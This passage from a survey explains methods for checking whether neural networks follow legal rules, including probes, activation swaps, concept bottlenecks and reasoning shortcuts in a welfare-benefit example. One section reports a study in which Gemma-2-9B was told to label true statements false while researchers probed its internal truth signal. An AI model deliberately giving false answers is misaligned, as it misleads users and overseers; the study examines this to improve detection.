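Two automatic scores measured how closely the passages matched what the model relied on. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when given only the passages, and comprehensiveness is high if its confidence drops without them. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and randomly chosen text scored 0.25 and 0.45.

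A legal expert then read only the passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. ISR's passages neither supported the outcome nor gave enough information to reach it in nine of the cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. A second expert, working from the facts of the same cases, had mostly chosen whole paragraphs.

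Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from lawyers' reasons. They may be right, but the highlighting technique could account for some of the difference. The expert noted that important words sometimes came just before or after a highlighted fragment, so the model may have used a relevant fact that the technique only partly highlighted. With one judge and ten cases, the study is good evidence that these highlights cannot justify a decision, but weaker evidence about what the model relied on.

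### Training a probe

Attribution deals in features, but a rule is made of conditions. To look for a condition directly, a researcher can train a probe. For pensionable age, this means running many claimants through the finished network, recording the activations of a hidden layer and labelling each record by whether the claimant is old enough. A small classifier then learns to predict that label from the activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is linear. For a layer of twelve nodes with activations h1 to h12, it learns twelve weights and a constant:

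```
predict "of pensionable age" when  w1·h1 + w2·h2 + ... + w12·h12 + b > 0
```

If the probe does well on new claimants, the condition can be read from that layer. But a probe can also do well for uninteresting reasons, and with the welfare benefit we can calculate how well it would do for those reasons alone.

A probe may read something that merely accompanies the condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on how common a word is. In the welfare data, the probe could most obviously rely on the outcome. All eligible claimants are of pensionable age, and 68% of the ineligible ones in multi-failure data are not. If the network is nearly always right, a probe that read only its decision would therefore score about 84% on age. The researcher can prevent this by using only claimants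 who fail some other condition, such as being the patient's spouse. The correct outcome is then the same for everyone, so the probe can't use it to infer age.

A linear probe may also be able to recover the condition directly from the input. The age threshold is 60 for women and 65 for men, so the age condition holds exactly when age minus five times "male" is at least 60. Because this formula is linear, a linear probe on the raw features could score 100%. A perfect score on the hidden layer might therefore only mean that the layer passes on age and sex.

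Probing for the distance condition is a better test. A linear probe on the raw features can classify all the out-patients correctly, but then at most half of the in-patients, for a total of 75%. A much higher score on the hidden layer would mean that the layer had combined distance with patient type. Since a layer with random weights might do this partly by chance, the researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

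### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a control task as well as a real one. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising the words.

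| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer did nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3% on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and on random labels its selectivity, and recommend using it to choose and interpret probes.

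Random labels are a more convincing control when probes score no better than chance on them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this result for networks trained on tasks with exact rules. On parity, probes for the real property scored between 99.97% and 100%, while the controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected by chance.

A random-label control does not detect a probe that relies on surface clues, because shuffling the labels removes those clues as well. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen a benchmark, therefore also requires comparing the probe with the best classifier built from the surface differences between the two groups of texts.

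### Legal factors in language models

That comparison affects how to interpret a recent result in law. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for 26 factors that legal experts use to compare American trade-secret disputes. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, such as "the plaintiff adopted no security measures". It resembles a condition of a rule, except that a single factor does not decide the case.

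A language model wrote short passages about invented companies, and two other models checked which factors each passage contained. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A person checked 220 of them and agreed with the labels on 217. Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear probe for every factor.

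For every factor in every model, the probe on the best layer had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new passages. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a passage, without a language model, was also nearly perfect. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models represent the factors as anything more than characteristic vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and suggest testing passages that change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, which would be a condition test set for the probe. For example, someone other than the plaintiff could take the security measures.

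They also tried to locate each factor more precisely with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. In each model's middle layer, the best single feature gave an average AUC of about 0.95. The best five gave about 0.99, compared with between 0.53 and 0.58 for five random features.

In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator of two legally distinct factors: that the plaintiff's information could be obtained by taking the product apart, and that the defendant had in fact obtained it that way. Probes on the full activations could distinguish passages about the two factors, but the shared feature suggests where a model might confuse them. Testing whether it does would require an intervention, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work.

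### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using natural language inference models and the tense of the main verb (past or present). They trained the models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose its answer.

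A probe could still read tense from these models. In one type of network, it scored 82.8% after training on past-tense sentences alone and 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed data. Most of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the researchers started from random word representations instead, the probe's score for that type of network fell to 61%. Modern language models already encode a lot of information before anyone gives them a rule, so finding "is over 65" in their activations does not show that it is there because of the pension rule or that the answer depends on it.

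*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activations. The network uses at most some of those directions, and we cannot tell which, if any, from accuracy alone.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the condition may be represented in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

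### Removing information

To find out whether a network uses a condition, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. One approach is to remove the information a probe can detect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT and measured how much its word predictions changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much that property mattered to the task.

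Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a similar comparison within a single probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly, and studied a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

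Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The difference was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the features that mattered only to the probe had some effect on the answers, though less than the shared ones.

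Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. The model did not become more honest or accurate. Removing features can show that an output depends on some information, but it can be hard to tell whether the removal damaged the model's representation of a condition or generally pushed the model towards one answer.

### Swapping one condition between two claimants

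A more precise intervention replaces the condition with its value from another case. The rule then predicts exactly what the output should be. For the age condition, the steps are:

1. Choose two claimants, a base and a source.
2. Run the source claimant through the network and record the activations that are thought to carry the age condition.
3. Run the base claimant, but replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
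4. Work out what the rule would say about the base claimant if the age condition had the source claimant's value, and compare.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. *PLOT* (2026) and other papers define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of pairs on which the network and the rule agree.

The simplest pair of cases is a man of 67 and a man of 40 who both meet the other five conditions. If certain activations represent the age condition, replacing the older man's with the younger man's should change the network's output from approval to refusal. But the output would also change if those activations represented the final decision instead of the age condition.

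A better pair avoids this ambiguity by using two people whom a network that follows the rule would refuse. The base is a man of 40 who meets every condition except age, and the source is a woman of 70 who is not the patient's wife. If the swap transfers only the age condition, the network should now approve the man, because he is the patient's husband and the network treats him as old enough. The swap could not have copied this approval, because neither original run contained one.

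This test makes sense only for a network that already behaves correctly. Bench-Capon's networks with one and two hidden layers approved the man of 40 from the start, so there was no age condition to transfer. Researchers who use interchange interventions usually check the model's accuracy first.

Swaps can also show that a network does not use information that a probe reads well, or that it does use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error. In the last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that process the shapes, but swapping those activations between pictures did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same parts, yet swapping their activations could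 change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the network has already moved the count to the part that produces its answer, and that the information still in the parts that process the shapes is left over.

### Conditions spread over several nodes

A swap can fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The rule is "a and b", true is 1 and false is 0, and the network has two hidden nodes:

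```
h1 = 0.94·a − 0.34·b
h2 = 0.34·a + 0.94·b
answer "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 > 0
```

This network is right in all four cases. In one test, only b is true in the base case, and both a and b are true in the source case. If h1 represents a, replacing its base value with its source value should change the answer to "true". The source value of h1 is 0.60 and the base value of h2 is 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false".

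The network represents a across both nodes, and the combination 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 recovers it. Swapping that combination and leaving the rest unchanged gives the right answer every time. There is likewise no reason to expect the welfare networks to represent pensionable age in a single node.

In larger networks, Geiger and colleagues search for such combinations by computer, using a method they call distributed alignment search. They tried it on a network that decides whether two statements, "w equals x" and "y equals z", are both true or both false. The search found a part of the activations for each statement, and swapping these parts gave the predicted answer in 100% of the tests. The network therefore computed the two conditions and then compared them.

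In a second experiment, which also reached 100%, the network had to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Some activations seemed to represent this relation, but further analysis showed that they contained the identities of the two words, which later layers could compare. In the welfare benefit example, a swap could likewise transfer the claimant's age and sex rather than the judgement that the claimant is old enough, and the output would be the same either way.

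In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts. The researchers compared several procedures that give the same correct answer for every price, so testing the answers alone could not have distinguished them. One checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and another measures its distance from the midpoint. After swaps based on checking the limits, the model gave the answer that procedure predicted at least as often as it was right without swaps, which was 85% of the time. For the midpoint and one other procedure, agreement with the predictions peaked at about 72%, with a baseline of about 60%.

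### Separating the condition from the answer

A search through thousands of activations may find a combination that works only for the cases it was fitted to. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guarded against this in *Test, then Route*, a study of how language models follow a rule with one condition. A typical prompt contained the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number.

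The design separates whether the condition is true from which word the model is about to produce, since the two usually go together. The base prompt has a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". The researchers copied activations into it, one layer at a time, from three other prompts. In two of these, the rule had "dog" and "cat" swapped.

| Source of the activations | Source's own answer | Result if the layer carries the condition | Result if the layer carries the answer |
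|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat | cat |
| Exchanged rule, number above 5 | cat | dog | cat |
| Exchanged rule, number not above 5 | dog | cat | dog |

Every row except the first can distinguish the two possibilities. In the English tests of Gemma-3-4B, the result followed the condition in layers 20 to 22. Copying from the second row's prompt never changed the answer there, and copying from the third row's prompt changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, and the result followed the answer word.

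Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in three open models from two families, with the rule and examples written in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, a middle layer met their preset criterion for carrying the condition separately. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed one cutoff (0.57 instead of 0.6) but met it two layers earlier. They also found similar layers in Gemma-3-4B for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

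They found no comparable mechanism for choosing the answer, though a search did find a direction that swapped "dog" and "cat" in 100% of the test cases in every model. The same direction worked at most 1.3% of the time on a rule about "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it still swapped "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. The direction was therefore specific to those two words, rather than part of a general step that turns a judgement into an answer. Without the test on new words, the perfect score would have looked like evidence for such a step.

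The separation could help someone checking a policy model locate a mistake. The model might correctly identify a claimant as too young but then give the wrong answer, or it might get the age wrong. Both mistakes produce the same output, but they need different repairs.

The study does not rule out that the middle layers carry the number itself and later layers compare it with 5. Two results count against this. The activations at the number's own position stop affecting the answer by layer 20, and swapping only a learned "truth" direction produces 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. The researchers say that swapping activations between rules with different limits would settle the question, but they did not run that test. For example, the number 4 satisfies "greater than 3" but not "greater than 5". If its activations from the first rule made a model treat the second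 as satisfied, they would have to carry the judgement and not the number. The models are also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the rule has one condition, while the hospital benefit has six.

### Extracting rules

Another approach is to turn the whole network into a list of readable rules. Bench-Capon thought this would work for single features because, for example, plotting the output against capital shows roughly where the limit is. He doubted it would work for combinations of features, since nothing in the network indicates which features to combine, and the extraction techniques he tried also missed the combinations. He thought a network was more useful for testing a hypothesis about the rule than for suggesting one.

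Anyone who proposes a rule still has to check that the network obeys it. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* studies this problem for several kinds of rule, including counting rules such as "at least four of five contributions". The paper proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU nodes, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to verify, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exist.

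The difficulty of the check depends on the size of the network. For a given set of active ReLU nodes, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. Twelve nodes have at most 4,096 patterns of activity, so a ReLU version of Bench-Capon's smallest network would be feasible to check. His network with three hidden layers had 37 hidden nodes, which allow up to about 137 billion patterns, although many of these may never occur.

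The paper also proves that no finite list of rules of the main kinds can give the exact numerical output of a ReLU network for every input, unless that output is constant. This matters less to a benefits office, which needs only the yes-or-no decision. A finite list can describe that decision exactly, but it may be far too long to read.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
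|---|---|---|
| Reversed network | A feature differs between eligible claimants and the average | Anything about the classifier |
| SHAP or LIME | The output depends on a feature | How the network combines features and where it sets limits |
| Highlighted passages | The prediction depends on some of this text | Which legally relevant fact, if any, the model took from it |
| Probe with controls | A condition is readable from a layer | Whether the output depends on it |
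| Removing information | The output depends on that information | Whether the information is the condition |
| Swapping activations | The output follows the condition as the rule predicts, for the tested pairs | Other cases, and other procedures that predict the same results |
| Formal check of a rule | The network obeys the rule on every input | How the network computes its answer |

SHAP and LIME only require running the classifier on chosen inputs, so an office can use them on a system it bought from someone else. Probes and swaps require access to the activations, which companies that sell language models rarely give. A developer who controls the training can also train the network to produce a separate output for each condition.

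Methods that examine activations cannot replace a condition test set. Suppose a network clearly represents an age condition internally but has learned a limit of 50 for everyone. A probe trained on claimants aged 40 and 70 would decode the condition perfectly, and every activation swap between such claimants would change the output as the rule predicts. The mistake would appear only when someone tested a claimant aged 55.

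## Training a model to report the conditions as well as the outcome

A developer can design the model to report whether the age condition is met, rather than search a finished network for that condition. One part of the model would read a claimant's letter and answer "true" or "false" for each of the six conditions, and another part would work out the outcome from those answers. An official could then see which condition a refused claimant had failed. This is useful only if each answer reflects whether the condition it is named after is met, which correct outcomes do not guarantee.

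### Concept bottlenecks and built-in rules

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a design in which the model learns both parts. (Researchers in this field call the conditions "concepts".) In one example, a function g predicts conditions such as "bone spurs present" from an image x, and a function f predicts the severity of arthritis from those conditions alone:

```
prediction = f(g(x))
```

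Training uses labels for the conditions as well as the outcomes. Bottleneck models, which predict the conditions as an intermediate step, were about as accurate on the final task as ordinary networks.

Training on labels for the conditions also penalizes a network much more for ignoring one of them. In multi-failure welfare data, ignoring age barely affects accuracy on outcomes, but a network that reported "old enough" for exactly the eligible claimants would get about 16% of the age labels wrong.

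However, the part of the model that recognises a condition is itself a classifier and can learn a shortcut, as the X-ray networks did when they partly relied on chest drains. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied interpretability methods to bottleneck models and found that their conditions did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

In a neuro-symbolic classifier, a network still recognises the conditions, but the developer writes the rule into the model. DeepProbLog, one such system, gives each condition a probability and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives the red light a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2. If the system treats the two conditions as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1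 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When "stop" is the correct answer, training pushes this probability towards 1, and raising the probability of either condition will do that, whether or not the condition is present in the picture.

Developers usually train these systems on outcomes alone, because labelling every condition is expensive. They rely on the built-in rule to make the network recognise the conditions correctly, but this can fail. In the welfare benefit example, suppose six recognisers feed the correct formula, but the ones for age and distance always output "true". The model would then make the same decisions as the age-and-distance shortcut, even though its formula is complete. Single-failure data would expose this mistake, but some other mistakes can't be detected from outcomes, however much data there is.

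### Reading every bit backwards

Take a rule whose outcome is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The input is a picture of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the same recogniser reads both. Suppose it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True bits | Correct outcome | Bits as read | Outcome from the bits as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
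| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The recogniser gets every outcome right even though it gets every bit wrong. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training outcomes as well as any model could, but the conditions it reports have the wrong meaning.

The table covers every possible pair, so more training data cannot help. The model would also pass any condition test set that scored only outcomes, because its outcomes match the rule's in every case. The only way to find the mistake is to compare the bits it reads with the true bits.

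The distance condition of the hospital benefit has the same form. A model could swap in-patients with out-patients and nearby hospitals with distant ones, and still be right about whether each claimant meets the condition.

The backwards reading may fail under a different rule. If the outcome were the sum of the two bits, two zeros would have to give 0 and two ones would have to give 2, and only the correct reading produces those sums.

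### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues give an example with more serious consequences. A car learns from pictures labelled "stop" or "go", with the built-in rule that it must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

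The confusion is possible because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the original rule unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts in general to such symmetries.

The hospital benefit is symmetrical too, because failing any one condition has the same effect as failing any other. A model that reads whole letters could judge eligibility perfectly while reporting that every refused claimant has too much capital. It would correctly refuse the man of 58 with £2,000 but give a false reason.

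Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) concede in a later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is to produce accurate outcomes that comply with the rule. The shortcuts matter when someone relies on the reported conditions to explain a decision, apply a new rule or prove that a car always stops for pedestrians.

### Counting the wrong solutions

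The 2023 paper shows how to count the possible reasoning shortcuts before training. Let g be a true combination of conditions and α(g) the combination that the network reports for it. The method counts the mappings α that leave every outcome in the training data correct:

```
rule(α(g)) = rule(g)   for every combination g in the training data
```

One of these mappings is correct, and the others are reasoning shortcuts. If the training data contain every combination and the network can learn any mapping, then for each of the n combinations that share an outcome, the network can report any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The total number of mappings is the product of these numbers over all the outcomes. For the two bits, each outcome has two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 mappings.

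The count depends on two assumptions. The input must always reveal the true conditions, so a letter can't leave out the person's age if age is one of them. The conditions must also determine a single outcome, with no room for discretion. The count includes only networks that give a definite answer for each combination of conditions, but under the same assumptions, every other perfect solution in a system like DeepProbLog is a mixture of these. So if the count is 1, a perfect fit to the outcomes guarantees that the network also identifies the conditions correctly.

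The rule and the architecture both affect the total. The figures for the hospital benefit are new calculations.

| Rule | How the network reads the input | Solutions, including the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two bits is 1 | Both bits together | 16 |
| Exactly one of two bits is 1 | Each bit separately, with one shared recogniser | 2 |
| An odd number of three bits are 1 | All bits together | 65,536 |
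| An odd number of three bits are 1 | Each bit separately, with one shared recogniser | 1 |
| Hospital benefit | The whole letter together | 63⁶³, a number with 114 digits |
| Hospital benefit | Each condition from its own features only | 1 |

The benefit's total is so large because 63 of the 64 combinations of its conditions lead to refusal. Giving each recogniser only the features for its own condition removes the ambiguity, because the model can then correctly refuse a claimant who fails on age alone only if the age recogniser outputs "false". Separating the features is easy in a table but hard in a letter, where one sentence may contain evidence for several conditions.

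When the count is large, outcomes cannot rule out the wrong solutions, but training will not necessarily find one. Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does with DeepProbLog and two other systems, on the three-bit rule and on adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination. Among models that fitted the outcomes almost perfectly, all those trained on the three-bit rule and 83% to 100% of those trained on addition had learned a reasoning shortcut. None had learned one when the networks read each bit or digit separately.

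Separate reading is not enough if the data leave out too many combinations. In another experiment, the training data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and no pair mixed even and odd digits. The even pairs give four equations, writing r(6) for the number that the network reads when it sees a 6:

```
r(0) + r(6) = 6      r(2) + r(8) = 10
r(4) + r(6) = 10     r(4) + r(8) = 12
```

The value of r(6) determines the other four readings, and any value from 1 to 6 keeps them all between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six solutions, which makes 36 combinations in total. The paper gives 49, but its equations allow only 36. One system, which used a method called Semantic Loss, had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits.

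A model that learns the rule as well as the conditions has even more ways to get the right outcomes while misreading the conditions. For example, if the true rule is "both bits are 1", a network could read every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1, learn the rule "both bits are 0", and still get every outcome right. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) calls such solutions joint reasoning shortcuts and extends the counting method to them.

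### Scoring the conditions separately

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a set of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts and have labels for the true conditions. It gives separate F1 scores for outcomes and conditions. It also tabulates the true conditions against the reported ones, which shows which conditions a model confuses, and measures "collapse", the share of possible answers that the model never gives. A model that used only four of the ten digits would have a collapse of 0.6.

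These are the results for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, a system that replaces true and false with degrees of truth:

| Task | System | Outcomes (F1) | Conditions (F1) | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
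| Patterns of shapes and colours | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Simulated driving | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

High collapse is a warning sign, but a network with low collapse can still report the wrong conditions. Logic Tensor Networks used the full range of shapes and colours and still got most of them wrong. The network that reads bits backwards would also have zero collapse.

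The driving task includes a version of the ambulance test, with the same conditions and a changed rule. DeepProbLog's outcome score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

If nobody has labelled the conditions, a tester can train several models and see whether they agree. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task in which a playing card's value is its rank multiplied by a number for its suit. The three of clubs and the two of spades are both worth 6, so a network can confuse them without affecting the total. Accuracy on the totals reached the same level in all five training runs, but accuracy on the cards varied widely. The problem did not occur in a version where every card had its own value. Disagreement between runs therefore reveals a problem, but the runs might also agree because they all learned the same wrong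 reading.

### Labelling a few conditions

A few labels can eliminate many wrong solutions. In the task with even and odd digits, labeling 4 and 9 leaves the correct solution as the only one that fits perfectly. Yet when Marconato and colleagues supplied those labels, DeepProbLog's score for digits stayed at 0.1 out of 100 because training had not reached a perfect fit. The score rose to 88.0 when they also rewarded the network for using all the digits about equally often.

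In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) found a more effective way to use a few labels. Their network turns each input into a point in space. Each condition's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the network classifies a new input by its distance from each prototype. The labelled examples therefore influence how the network learns from every unlabelled case. With one labelled example of each condition, the F1 score for conditions rose from 4% to 96% on the digits task and from 25% to 94% on the patterns of shapes and colours.

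This works best when examples of the same condition resemble each other, as handwritten sevens do, but two acts that violate proper social conduct may have little in common. Real driving scenes are also harder. According to the August 2026 version of Marconato and colleagues' overview, neither prototypes nor ordinary labels for the conditions removed every reasoning shortcut on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures. In the 2023 experiments on that collection, labels raised DeepProbLog's score for conditions from 39.4 to 60.5 out of 100 but lowered its score for outcomes from 71.4 to 68.2.

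### Adding tasks or constraints

Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that depend on the same conditions. Marconato and colleagues used the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. A network can get all three right by misreading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If it must also give the products, this reading fails because it makes 0 × 2 equal to 1. DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on recognizing the digits when trained on sums alone, 37.6 when trained on products alone and 99.8 when trained on both.

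The extra task has to separate the conditions that the network might confuse. In the overview's example, asking whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out one wrong reading but leaves another. For the hospital benefit, past decisions on a state pension could help fix the meaning of "of pensionable age", because the two schemes share that condition and differ in others.

A developer can also add facts to the rule. With the added constraint that a light cannot be red and green at once, the model can no longer report a red light when a picture shows a pedestrian and a green light. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints together in one matrix, and concludes that such choices about how to connect the rule to the network are critical.

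### Measuring uncertainty

Where a reasoning shortcut remains possible, the model should at least be uncertain about the conditions it affects. Many neuro-symbolic systems cannot express this uncertainty because they give each condition an independent probability. Suppose the picture shows a 1 followed by a 0. A model that allowed for the backwards reading would give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. But if it gives each bit an independent probability of one half, all four pairs get a quarter, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which lead to the wrong outcome. Training on outcomes therefore pushes the model to be confident in one reading, which may be the wrong one.

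A method called bears avoids this by training several recognisers to fit the outcomes in different ways and averaging their answers. In the driving example, one recogniser might confuse pedestrians with red lights while another makes the opposite mistake, so the average is uncertain about both but confident about green lights. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that five to ten recognisers are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single model that can represent dependencies between conditions. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

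Neither method corrects the conditions by itself, but both can show which labels to collect. If the recognisers agree on whether claimants are married to the patient but disagree on their ages, an official can label the age condition in a few of those letters instead of checking all six conditions in every file.

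## Changing the training data and testing again

To label individual conditions, an official has to read each file, and the model needs a separate output for every condition. Changing only the training cases is often simpler. If a network approves claimants of 40, its training data probably contained too few people who were ineligible only because of their age. The developer adds such cases, trains the network again and repeats all the tests, including those it passed the first time. Steging and colleagues make this the last step of their method and call the new cases a tailored training set.

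### Which cases to add

Adding a few well-chosen cases can make a shortcut much less accurate on the training data, as the formula for shortcut accuracy shows. A classifier that ignores age and distance makes about 6 mistakes in 2,400 multi-failure cases. If the developer adds 100 claimants who fail on age alone and 100 who fail on distance alone, the same classifier makes about 206 mistakes in 2,600 cases, and its accuracy on the training data falls from 99.8% to 92.1%.

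Bench-Capon concluded that a network is more likely to identify a condition correctly if more of its training cases lie close to the boundary. Single-failure data may still contain few such cases. For example, a set of 2,400 cases has 200 claimants who are too young, but their ages start at 0, and only about 16 are within five years of the limit.

### The welfare networks after retraining

Bench-Capon replaced his training data with 2,400 single-failure cases. The networks with one and two hidden layers then scored 97.91% and 98.08% on single-failure test cases, up from 72% and 77%, and still scored 99.25% and 99.00% on regular ones. The network with three hidden layers did not converge, and its accuracy never rose much above 80%. A classifier that ignores age and distance would score 83.3% on this data, so the network may have learned something like the old shortcut, but the paper does not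 give the response curves needed to check this.

In the networks that converged, age and distance began to affect the output. The output rose steeply with age, and women correctly qualified five years earlier than men, but both qualified 15 years too early, women at 45 and men at 50. The distance curve was almost exact for in-patients. For out-patients the change came at too short a distance, so at 40 miles the spouses of both kinds of patient qualified.

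A classifier can score 98% even if it has learned an age limit that is 15 years too low. Claimants who fail on age make up a twelfth of a single-failure test set, and the error affects only about a quarter of them, so it lowers the score by about two percentage points.

Steging and colleagues repeated the retraining in 2021. These are their average scores for networks with one hidden layer, in percent:

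| Training data | Regular | Single-failure | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 multi-failure cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 multi-failure cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

With 2,400 cases, the age and distance scores rose by about 35 points, but regular accuracy fell by almost three, a drop that had not occurred in 1993. Nobody has explained the difference, and the 1993 paper leaves out too many training details for anyone to check. With 50,000 cases, the scores improved with almost no loss of regular accuracy. The response curves, for networks with three hidden layers, changed at the correct distance even with the small training set, but at the correct ages only with the large one.

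The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the networks refused eligible and ineligible claimants. Most ineligible claimants in the regular set fail several conditions and are easy to refuse, so nearly all the mistakes there are probably refusals of eligible people. If so, the networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases refused about 8% of eligible claimants, compared with at most 2% before. But they also correctly refused about 82% of claimants who were too young, up from 17%, and about 79% of those at the wrong distance, up from almost none. After training on 50,000 single-failure cases, the networks refused less than 1% of eligible claimants, 98% of claimants who were too young and 95% of claimants at the wrong distance.

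An office with only 2,400 cases would therefore have to decide whether catching more ineligible claimants is worth refusing more eligible ones. It might do better by adding single-failure cases to its old data. Both studies replaced the training set completely, so they do not show how few new cases would have been enough.

Despite his success, Bench-Capon concluded that developers can prepare such data only if they already know something about the conditions, and that the work then starts to resemble building a conventional rule-based system.

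### The right to a fair trial

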